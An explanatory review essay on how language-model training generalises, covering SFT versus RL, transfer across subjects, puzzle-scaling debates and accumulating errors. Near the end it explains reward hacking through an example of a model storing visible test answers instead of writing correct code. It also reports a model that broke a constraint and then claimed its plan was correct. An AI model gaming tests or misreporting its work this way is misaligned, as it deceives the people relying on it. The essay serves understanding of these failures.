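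The claim that SFT can match RL needs qualifying, because 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model that had already been through RL. The other 10% came from a larger model. Someone therefore has to run RL before another model can imitate the results. Still, the experiment shows that learning by imitation in one field can improve a model's performance in others, so imitation does not in itself make a model narrow.

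The ten-point gain outside mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because three of the twelve tests account for about four fifths of it. On one of them, a multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro, RL raised the score from 9.2 to 45.7. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. After SFT on one solution per problem from the larger model, the score was 1.1%, which is too far below guessing to be explained by ignorance. Most likely the model gave its answers in a form that the grading program could not read, and RL fixed this. On two tests where the untrained model's score was not suspiciously low, RL added 3.5 and 0.1 points.

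### The same facts, taught in two ways

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used in-context learning to separate what a model can work out from what it learns through fine-tuning. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, then asked questions that required it to reverse or combine those facts.

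One set of facts described invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, the model had to pick the right name out of four when given only the description, and it scored close to zero. With the same sentences in its prompt, it was almost always right. With neither the fine-tuning nor the sentences in its prompt, it scored at about chance level, as expected for invented people.

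A score near zero is worse than the model would get by guessing. The training data also included a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came before their descriptions and sometimes after. When the fine-tuned model had to complete a description with a name, it always chose one that had come after a description in training. Like the models trained on letter puzzles, it had learned a simple wrong rule that fitted its examples.

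A larger set of facts had the same structure as real knowledge about animals and objects but used invented words, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Fine-tuning did a little better on this set. The model could sometimes reverse a fact if other facts supported the same conclusion. For example, if it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can also use the wings to infer that eagles are birds. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better overall.

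Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, including reversed statements and links between documents. Adding these sentences to the fine-tuning data greatly improved the fine-tuned model, which did better on many tests than the model with the facts in its prompt. The added sentences contained no new facts, only inferences that a model could make with the text in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning had not led the model to make them.

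A failure after fine-tuning can therefore come from the way the model was taught. Someone who fine-tunes a model on company policies and finds that it cannot apply them to a new case should try putting the policies in the prompt before concluding that the case is too hard for it. If the model then succeeds, better training data may be enough. (The prompt does make things easier in one respect, since the model can look the facts up and does not have to recall them.)

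Some failures remained, including in the hardest test, where the training data gave only the larger category that a category belonged to and the model had to infer all its other properties. Putting the facts in the prompt hardly helped, so this failure may have been a limit of the model itself, which dates from 2024. Most of the tests concerned facts, whereas the dispute over frontier models is mainly about skills. Lampinen and colleagues did test one skill, an invented procedure similar to taking a derivative in calculus. On new combinations of its rules, putting examples in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on them, especially when there were few examples.

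### From office work to software

Kruer and Amodei would predict different results if a lab trained a model on many kinds of office work but left out one profession. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, leaving out software engineering. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such data has wide effects.

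The collection had 363 training tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, calendars, web browsing and command-line work. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. After each attempt, a program checked the result, such as the contents of a file the model had to produce, against a list of criteria. The model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and is free to download.

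The model rarely completed any of these tasks at first, even when given four attempts, so RL would have had few successes to reinforce. Mehta and colleagues therefore started with SFT, training the model to imitate 3,000 attempts at the same tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6, all of which had scored above 0.9. Then they ran RL.

The reward in RL was the share of criteria the model met. If that share was below one half, the model could instead earn up to 0.40 for visible effort: 0.05 for each of its first six tool uses, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using a variety of tools. This gave the model something to learn from on tasks it could not yet do.

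| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out of 40 tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (resolving issues in real software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
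| Terminal-Bench 2 (difficult command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

The largest gain, on the 40 hold-out tasks, is the weakest evidence of transfer. These tasks were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the training tasks, with the same tools, style of instruction and kind of grader. If the graders often look for a finished file and the model learns always to save one, its hold-out score will rise even if its spreadsheets are no better. Mehta and colleagues make this argument themselves and treat the hold-out only as a check that training worked. The gain is also just seven tasks, from 4 solved to 11.

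Toolathlon is a separate benchmark, but it is related to the training. It inspired the collection, which reused some of its tool interfaces, and Mehta and colleagues looked at its leaderboard when they chose the two models. They kept the tasks and graders of all five outside benchmarks, including Toolathlon, out of training. The other four also share some tools and skills with the collection, though less directly.

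SWE-Bench Pro gives the best evidence, since the collection contained no software engineering and the benchmark is large. The fine-tuned model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks, a gain of 5.8 percentage points. Mehta and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but if the two sets of results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so luck in the choice of tasks would rarely produce a gain this large. This estimate does not account for variation between training runs. The study reports only one run, and a second with the same data might have gained more or less.

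To see how training on spreadsheets helped a model with software, Mehta and colleagues compared its work before and after and found that it had become more careful. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 37.5%. Its code changes added 112 lines on average, down from 416, and it reread the same information less often.

In one task, the model had to change how a program handled certain characters, but an existing test still checked for the old behaviour. The original model restored that behaviour to make the test pass, while the trained model correctly treated the test as out of date. In a similar office task, the original model had to plan a timetable using only second-year courses, but it broke that condition while fixing a different problem and then reported that the plan was correct. In both kinds of work, it helps to keep to the original request while fixing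 a detail.

These examples are persuasive as descriptions, but Mehta and colleagues chose them by looking for cases where the trained model succeeded and the original failed. The reward for effort may also explain part of the improvement, because it directly encouraged the model to keep using tools and to finish. They did not test this by running the training without that reward. An earlier evaluation found a rise from 0% to 16.5% on Toolathlon's office tasks, and some of that gain may simply come from the model making a proper attempt.

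Another possible source of the software skill is Kimi K2.6, which supplied the examples in the first stage. It may have picked up careful habits from training on code, and the new model could have copied them while learning to fill in spreadsheets. In that case, the office tasks passed on habits that originally came from code. Mehta and colleagues cannot rule this out because they tested only the result of SFT and RL together.

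### The questions and the scoring

The graders in that experiment could check a finished file. Many requests, such as requests for advice, have no result that a fixed rule can check. For these, developers can use a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences to score whole responses. Comparisons between RL with fixed rules and RL with reward models usually change both the questions and the scoring. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) varied them separately, mainly on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters.

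Each version trained on 5,000 prompts or examples. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and another language model judges the responses.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| RL on mathematics, scored by correct answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
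| RL on mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| RL on chat prompts, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| SFT on mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| SFT on conversations | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

RL on chat prompts improved mathematics performance almost as much as RL on mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a reference answer. Better formatting explains little of this improvement. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that RL on chat prompts cut reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0% of the problems, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer accounted for only 1.8% before training. They did not report a similar check for programming, where RL on mathematics raised scores by 24.4 points.

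Most of the model's mathematical ability probably came from pretraining, and RL on conversation made the model use it more reliably. The model had already made most of its gains in mathematics and code after 1,000 prompts, which supports this explanation because that is very little material from which to learn either subject. The reward model may also have given higher scores to sound reasoning, and so passed on some of its knowledge of what a correct solution looks like.

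Imitation did much worse than RL in the two SFT rows, but the training data were unequal in the way that Hou and colleagues describe. The SFT models went through 5,000 fixed examples three times, while each RL run learned from about 61,000 fresh attempts.

The scoring method mattered for open-ended requests. Amodei says that models already generalise substantially from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it cannot, and the results in the table partly support this. RL on mathematics, scored against correct answers, raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, a little under half of the 56.9-point gain from RL on chat prompts scored by a reward model. On Arena-Hard, the gain from mathematics was about 70% of the gain from chat prompts.

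Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. This suggests that adding checkable subjects is not enough to improve open-ended work. The comparison favours the reward model somewhat, since it and the benchmarks' judge both measure what people tend to like in a response. But longer or better-looking answers don't explain the whole difference, because the model trained on chat still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a version of Arena-Hard that corrects for length and formatting.

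### Transfer from one subject to another

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how well gains from reinforcement learning carry over between subjects. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier work had tested models on the subjects they were trained on, and compared openly available models on new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), two of whom also worked on that study, cite it in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* as evidence that the generalisation is fragile, but their own results are more favourable.

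They trained a model with 4 billion parameters separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and SQL, the language for querying databases. The aim was a guarantee: a figure that the model's true accuracy almost certainly exceeds. For new problems in the subject it practised, the guarantee has this form:

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

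Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of attempts at each and δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. C, which was missing from the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, is the number of bits needed to write down how training changed the model. If the model had memorised its training problems, C would be large and the guarantee would be worthless.

To keep C small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a model with RL in the usual way, then had a second copy learn from it with very little change to the copy itself. In the mathematics version, the entire change to the copy fits into 7,726 bits, less than one kilobyte.

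When they tested each version on the other three subjects, the term with C dropped out, because they had fixed the model before drawing the test problems. Only an ordinary margin for sampling error was left:

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

where m now counts the test problems. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts at each and 95% confidence, the margin comes to 2.4 points. The published figures for transfer are therefore lower bounds on accuracy, and the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues measured must have been about 2.4 points higher.

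In nine of the twelve pairs of subjects, the lower bound on the fine-tuned model's accuracy was above the untrained model's accuracy. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on. It helped with all three others, and for general knowledge the bound was 25.9 points above the untrained model's accuracy. The worst result came from training on SQL and testing on mathematics, where the bound was 21.0%, 4.0 points below the untrained model's 25.0%. Adding the margin back gives an accuracy of about 23.4%, so the real loss was probably nearer to 1.6 points.

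Training on mathematics may have raised general knowledge scores so much partly because it gave the model practice with the answer format, which involves little knowledge or reasoning. In both subjects, the model had to put its final answer inside the same marker, and the grader gave no credit for a correct answer without it. Programming and SQL use other formats, and training on them also improved general knowledge scores, but by less. The shared format may account for some of the difference.

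Training on other subjects helped least in mathematics, where only one of the three bounds was above the untrained model's accuracy. SQL gained a little more, but none of its bounds exceeded 13%. By contrast, training on SQL itself raised the model's average reward from 0.04 to about 0.64. The SQL task requires the model to query an unfamiliar database over several turns and give its final answer in a strict format, and the model evidently learns little of this from training on other subjects.

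The mathematics version's change takes up less than a kilobyte, which is far too little to hold much new knowledge of other subjects. As with the 1,000 prompts that were enough for Yin and colleagues, the training must mainly have altered how the model used what it already knew. That can produce large gains in other subjects, but only within the limits of what the model learned in pretraining.

### How large is the transfer?

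A five-point gain means more on a test where the model was already doing well, so gains are easier to compare as the share of earlier failures that training removed. If a model fails 80 out of 100 tasks before training and 72 afterwards, training has removed 10% of its failures.

| Training | Failures removed in the practised field | Failures removed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| RL on mathematics, 7 billion parameters (Hou and colleagues) | 14% on five mathematics tests | 15% on twelve other reasoning tests |
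| RL on mathematics with correct answers, 4 billion parameters (Yin and colleagues) | 29% on MATH500 | 59% on HumanEval, none on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) |
| SFT and RL on office work, 122 billion parameters (Mehta and colleagues) | 19% on the hold-out | 7% on SWE-Bench Pro, 5% on Terminal-Bench 2 |

In the two smaller models, gains outside mathematics sometimes matched or exceeded those in mathematics. Both were base models, which have only been pretrained and have had little practice at answering questions. Almost any training that gets such a model to work through a problem and state an answer will help it in many subjects. The model that learned office work was already competent with tools, as its 54.8% on customer service shows, so it had fewer easy gains left. The proportional drop in its failures on software was between a quarter and two fifths of the drop on the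 office hold-out.

That fraction is uncertain, because the hold-out gain is based on only seven tasks and may include tricks that work only within the collection. Excluding those tricks would make the software gain look larger by comparison. Kruer's view implies that software skill should have stayed about the same, but it improved. The trained model still failed almost three quarters of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, however, so a lab that wanted a model to program well would have good reason to buy software tasks too.

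Mehta and colleagues found that a second pass of RL over the 363 tasks brought no improvement and that a third made the model worse. They suspect that the model had begun to overfit, and that more varied tasks would help more than further repetition. However, they trained on a collection of only one size, so their results don't show how quickly the gains on software tasks would grow with more varied office tasks.

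## Do frontier models fail under small changes to a task?

Outsiders can take a task that a frontier model already does well, change a detail that should make no difference, and test the model again. They can do this even though they can't remove a kind of task from the model's training and see what happens.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant facts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 new versions of each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned each question into a template and filled in new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested were small open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but they also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

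21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new set. One possible reason is that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation in scores between the 50 sets as evidence of fragile reasoning. One model, Gemma2-9B, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But a model with an 80% chance of solving each question would show a gap of about 18 points by luck alone, so occasional random errors could explain this spread. The lower average score on new questions is better evidence of fragile reasoning.

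The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant fact to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such additions cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, the weakest model on this test, by more than 65%, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell significantly.

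Almost every number in a school problem matters, so a model can do well in training by using all of them. This would be another simple but wrong rule that fits the training data, like those the letter-puzzle models learned. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant fact, usually didn't help. But a few models that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved a lot, so the habit can be corrected in some models.

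Two years later, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the renumbering in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. Their program works out the formula behind a problem, chooses new numbers of a similar size, calculates the new answer and edits the text. In one original problem, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. In the new version, she sells to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May. The researchers used only questions that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had answered correctly in their original form.

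| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, renumbered | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31 billion parameters) | 81.35% | 74.18% | 94.47% | 98.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 82.95% | 80.60% | 88.43% | 96.62% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 94.25% | 87.84% | 95.94% | 98.81% |

MAWPS is a set of shorter and more regular problems.

Barker and colleagues report that renumbering GSM8K questions lowered the models' scores by 12 to 26 points. They subtracted each model's score on the renumbered questions from 100%, which assumes that every model had answered all the original questions correctly, but only GPT-OSS had. Measured from each model's actual score on the original questions, the drops are 2 to 7 points.

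That comparison probably understates the effect, because leaving out the questions that GPT-OSS got wrong made the renumbered set easier. All three models scored higher on the renumbered MAWPS problems than on the originals, presumably for this reason. The true drops on GSM8K probably lie between the two sets of figures. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions, since only automatic checks screened the rewritten questions, and the rewriting program could produce a trustworthy new version for just 39% of the GSM8K questions.

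All three are open models, and more capable closed models were available by 2026. The results show that capable open models were still sensitive to new numbers, but not whether frontier models were.

### Familiar puzzles and unfamiliar lists

Models can also fail when a task is too close to something in their training data. In 2025, researchers rewrote famous mathematics and logic puzzles so that the answers became trivial. A river-crossing puzzle in this style might give the farmer a boat large enough for the wolf, the goat and the cabbage at once. Modern models did very well on the famous puzzles but tended to fail on these "unpuzzles", and their errors suggested that they had memorised the originals.

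The same models could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently, so they had the ability, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle kept them from using it. Kruer's image of a "small neighborhood" doesn't capture this well, because an unpuzzle's wording is about as close to the training data as a new question's can be, and a less familiar description would have made it easier.

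Another kind of change leaves the whole procedure alone and replaces only the things it applies to. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, asked models to count the items in a list. Each list held one kind of item, such as cities, chemicals, phone numbers or emojis, with no duplicates and a vertical bar between items. They compared each model's accuracy on the kind of item it counted best with its accuracy on the kind it counted worst:

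| Model | Gap between best and worst kind of item |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 points |
| Kimi K2 | 6 points |

The abstract's figure of "over 40%" applies only to o3. The reported gaps are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that each kind of item was tested on 80 lists. With samples that small, six equally easy kinds could show a gap of 10 points or more by chance, so the results for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are weak evidence. The other two gaps are too large to dismiss as chance.

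Ríos-García and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. Telling the models what separated the items, or putting a tag around every item, made little difference to o3 or Claude. The gaps remained when every list had the same number of tokens. Most models were also better at marking individual items than at counting them, so the difficulty was mainly in keeping count. Giving o3 more time to reason left its accuracy about the same and, if anything, widened the gap.

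They found larger gaps in the models that counted better, and concluded that better models are more fragile. A simpler explanation is that a model can't show a large gap if it counts everything badly.

These counting results are some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because the lists were the same length, the instruction was the same and the answer was a single number. Fine-tuning on unrelated material also changed which kinds of item a model counted badly, so nobody could predict which kinds those would be. However, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from the first half of 2025.

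### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely discussed test of this kind changed the size of a puzzle while keeping its rules. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fail completely once a puzzle grows beyond a certain size. Newspapers including *The Guardian* covered the result, and critics of language models took it as proof that the models do not reason. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles:

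| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
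| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given order by moving the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to N |

They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program followed the list of moves and counted an attempt as correct only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position.

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy started to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model also wrote out less reasoning, although it had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable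 reasoning".

A larger puzzle is a length shift, like the one on which the models trained on four-letter strings failed, but the reasoning models failed differently. With ten disks, they typically made about a hundred legal moves before their first illegal one, so they were not simply repeating solutions to a smaller puzzle.

### Answers too long to write and puzzles with no solution

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, was the first published reply. It pointed out that the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the answer for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, but the answer for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit, so any model would have failed on the largest puzzles, whatever its ability.

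The limit cannot explain the collapse at seven to nine disks, as Lawsen concedes. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also put the limit at around 13 disks, but they wrongly took this to be the size at which the models had started to fail. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a repeat of the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models in which no answers were cut off.

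Some answers ended early for another reason. Lawsen cites a replication in which a model described the pattern of moves and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The grading program would count this as a failure to solve the puzzle. This behaviour may also explain why the working got shorter as the puzzles grew, since a model that isn't going to list a thousand moves has less to work out.

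Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and almost all the answers were correct, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models can write the method as code, but not that they can work through the steps themselves. Programs for this puzzle are also common enough that a model could have memorised one.

River Crossing had a worse fault, because some of its puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, and that boat cannot get six or more pairs across. A model that correctly said the puzzle was unsolvable would have scored zero. The revised version of the paper leaves out these cases, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks, but describes the problem only as a shift in the "puzzle dynamics".

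The original models also failed on solvable puzzles with only three pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule at about the fourth move. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two, or with as many as 100 pairs in a boat for four. They present this as a reversal of the original finding.

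But a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. One pair can escort each of the others across in turn, and no actor is ever without an agent. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings, but these repeat the same two steps. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work and the model has to search for one. Those puzzles were in the original test and have solutions, so part of the original finding still holds.

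Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do badly at River Crossing because the web contains few examples of its larger versions. That would support the sceptics' view that success depends on how well the training data covers a task. Lawsen's explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but almost no choices, since a simple rule gives each move. Gemini's results fit Lawsen's explanation better, although nobody in this exchange knew how often each puzzle appeared in the training data.

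Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This does not necessarily show that models cannot follow instructions. For the Tower of Hanoi, the same result would be expected if the models already knew the method and made mistakes in carrying it out. For Checker Jumping, the method was a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution themselves.

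### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of making m moves without a mistake is then

P = pᵐ

The Tower of Hanoi turns this into a severe test, because every extra disk doubles the number of moves.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 13 disks (8,191) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
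| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 44% |

A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right on puzzles of every size would score almost perfectly with five disks and close to zero with thirteen, even though its ability is the same on both.

DeepSeek-R1's published score fell from 18.2% with eight disks to zero with nine, which is unsurprising if the model makes occasional errors at a constant rate per move. An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and this roughly squares the chance of success, reducing it to about 3%. At that rate, a run of 25 attempts would contain no successes about 43% of the time.

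Shojaee and colleagues reply that the errors come too early for length to be the cause. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. This is a good argument against the token limit as the cause, but not against accumulated errors, because a model that gets 1% of its moves wrong will make its first error after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle is.

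They also set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose its most probable next token, and it still failed at eight disks. They infer that random token choices do not cause the collapse. But there is only one standard puzzle with eight disks, and at temperature zero the model gives essentially the same answer to it every time, so the test amounts to a single attempt. The errors could also arise in the model's calculations rather than in the random choice of a token.

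A constant error rate does not fully explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy per move seems to have fallen as the puzzles grew. An accuracy of 99% per move would fit a first error after about 100 moves, but it predicts only 73% success with five disks, where Claude was almost perfect. Claude also sometimes made its first error earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for this. A transformer decides at each step which earlier tokens to use, and in long repetitive tasks it gives slight weight to tokens that don't matter. In their account, these small disturbances build up with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. If the disturbance can point in two independent directions, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c reduces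 to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where r measures the noise. The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Errors build up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The results in the second column stay near 100% for longer and then drop more steeply, much like the Tower of Hanoi scores. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks, sending about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks at random to rule out memorised solutions and gave the models a simple rule for every move. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the formula fitted the collapse well.

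A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and many formulas could fit a smoothly falling curve. The formula failed completely only once, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. The model's accuracy was erratic, but it followed the curve once the prompt required a particular method. The model had probably been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. A person who knows how to add would not do this, so accumulated noise doesn't explain all of the inconsistency.

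### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time. The model had to keep a running total of the matching numbers. Almost every model got the first step right, but even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its attempts.

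To find out why, the researchers altered the record of the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. This also happened with larger models. The reason may be that models predict likely text, and a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier total was wrong. It also let models handle much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers each model could add in one go and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

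If the error rate is constant, a model with accuracy p per step can complete about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps with a chance s of making no mistakes. By this formula, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540. Both are right more than 99.8% of the time on a single step, so a short test would hardly distinguish them, but one can complete tasks 18 times as long as the other. Progress on long tasks can therefore come from small gains in reliability, without the model learning any new kind of task. The same arithmetic means that a failure on a long task says little about whether the model could do each part.

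### Other reasons for a wrong answer

If a model fails because of how it has to carry out a task, changing the method should help. Raju and Netrapalli tried this with multiplication. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write each number as a polynomial, which labels each digit with its place, so that the model could find the right digits more easily. With this instruction, the cheaper Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

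Tools can make a larger difference. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini river-crossing puzzles. When it couldn't run code, it failed with five pairs and sometimes declared a solvable puzzle impossible. When it could, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that held four. Its first plan was wrong, but it tested the plan, found the error and chose another method. The older GPT-4o had the same tools, but it ran a faulty plan and presented the result as a solution. This compares a few conversations and doesn't measure success rates, but it shows that tools help only if a model checks what it does with them.

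Shojaee and colleagues object that tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure, just as a calculator would defeat the purpose of an arithmetic exam. This objection is reasonable if the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided. It matters less if the question is whether frontier models can do unfamiliar work, because their users can usually let them run code for it.

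Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still struggled from about eight disks, which they took as evidence of a limit in its thinking. Splitting the task into stages removed the limit on output length, but accumulated errors still affected the result because one wrong move anywhere ruined the attempt.

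*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that deals with both. It splits the task into single moves and asks for each move repeatedly until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. It also discards answers that look unreliable. The system completed a task of more than a million steps, about the length of the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, without a mistake.

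If each answer is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, waiting until one answer leads by three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion. The chance of completing a million moves is then about 99.9%. Voting would not help if the model made the same mistake every time, as it might when given an irrelevant fact or a famous puzzle. The success of voting in this task therefore suggests that most of the errors were occasional slips.

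## Why do some shifts lead to reward hacking instead of plain failure?

When a model could not solve a puzzle or count a list, it gave a wrong answer and got a low score. Other tasks also allow a high score without doing the work, and a model may get one that way. Kruer counts both outcomes as failures to generalise. But a plain failure suggests that the model lacks an ability, while a hack suggests that it has learned to pursue the wrong thing.

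Suppose a shop asks a model to write a function that calculates postage, at 4 euros for the first kilogram and 2 euros for each further one. The tests cover parcels of 1, 2 and 5 kilograms, with the answers 4, 6 and 12. In training, the model worked on similar tasks but could not see the tests, so in practice only a correct formula would pass. The goals "write correct code" and "make the tests pass" therefore led to the same behaviour and earned the same reward. But the shop gives the model a folder that includes the tests, so it can pass with a program that only stores the three answers, even though that program can't price a parcel of 3 kilograms.

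If the model gets the formula wrong, the tests fail and the programmer knows at once, but if it stores the three answers, the tests pass and the shop learns of the problem from a customer. The tests were meant to measure whether the postage was correct, and they did so throughout training. They stopped doing so only when the model could see them. As with the letter puzzles, two rules had fitted the training data equally well.

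### Selecting a behaviour by its reward

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which they could watch RL favour one behaviour over another. A policy is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy responds differently to different kinds of prompt. They treat a model as a mixture of N such policies:

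π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)
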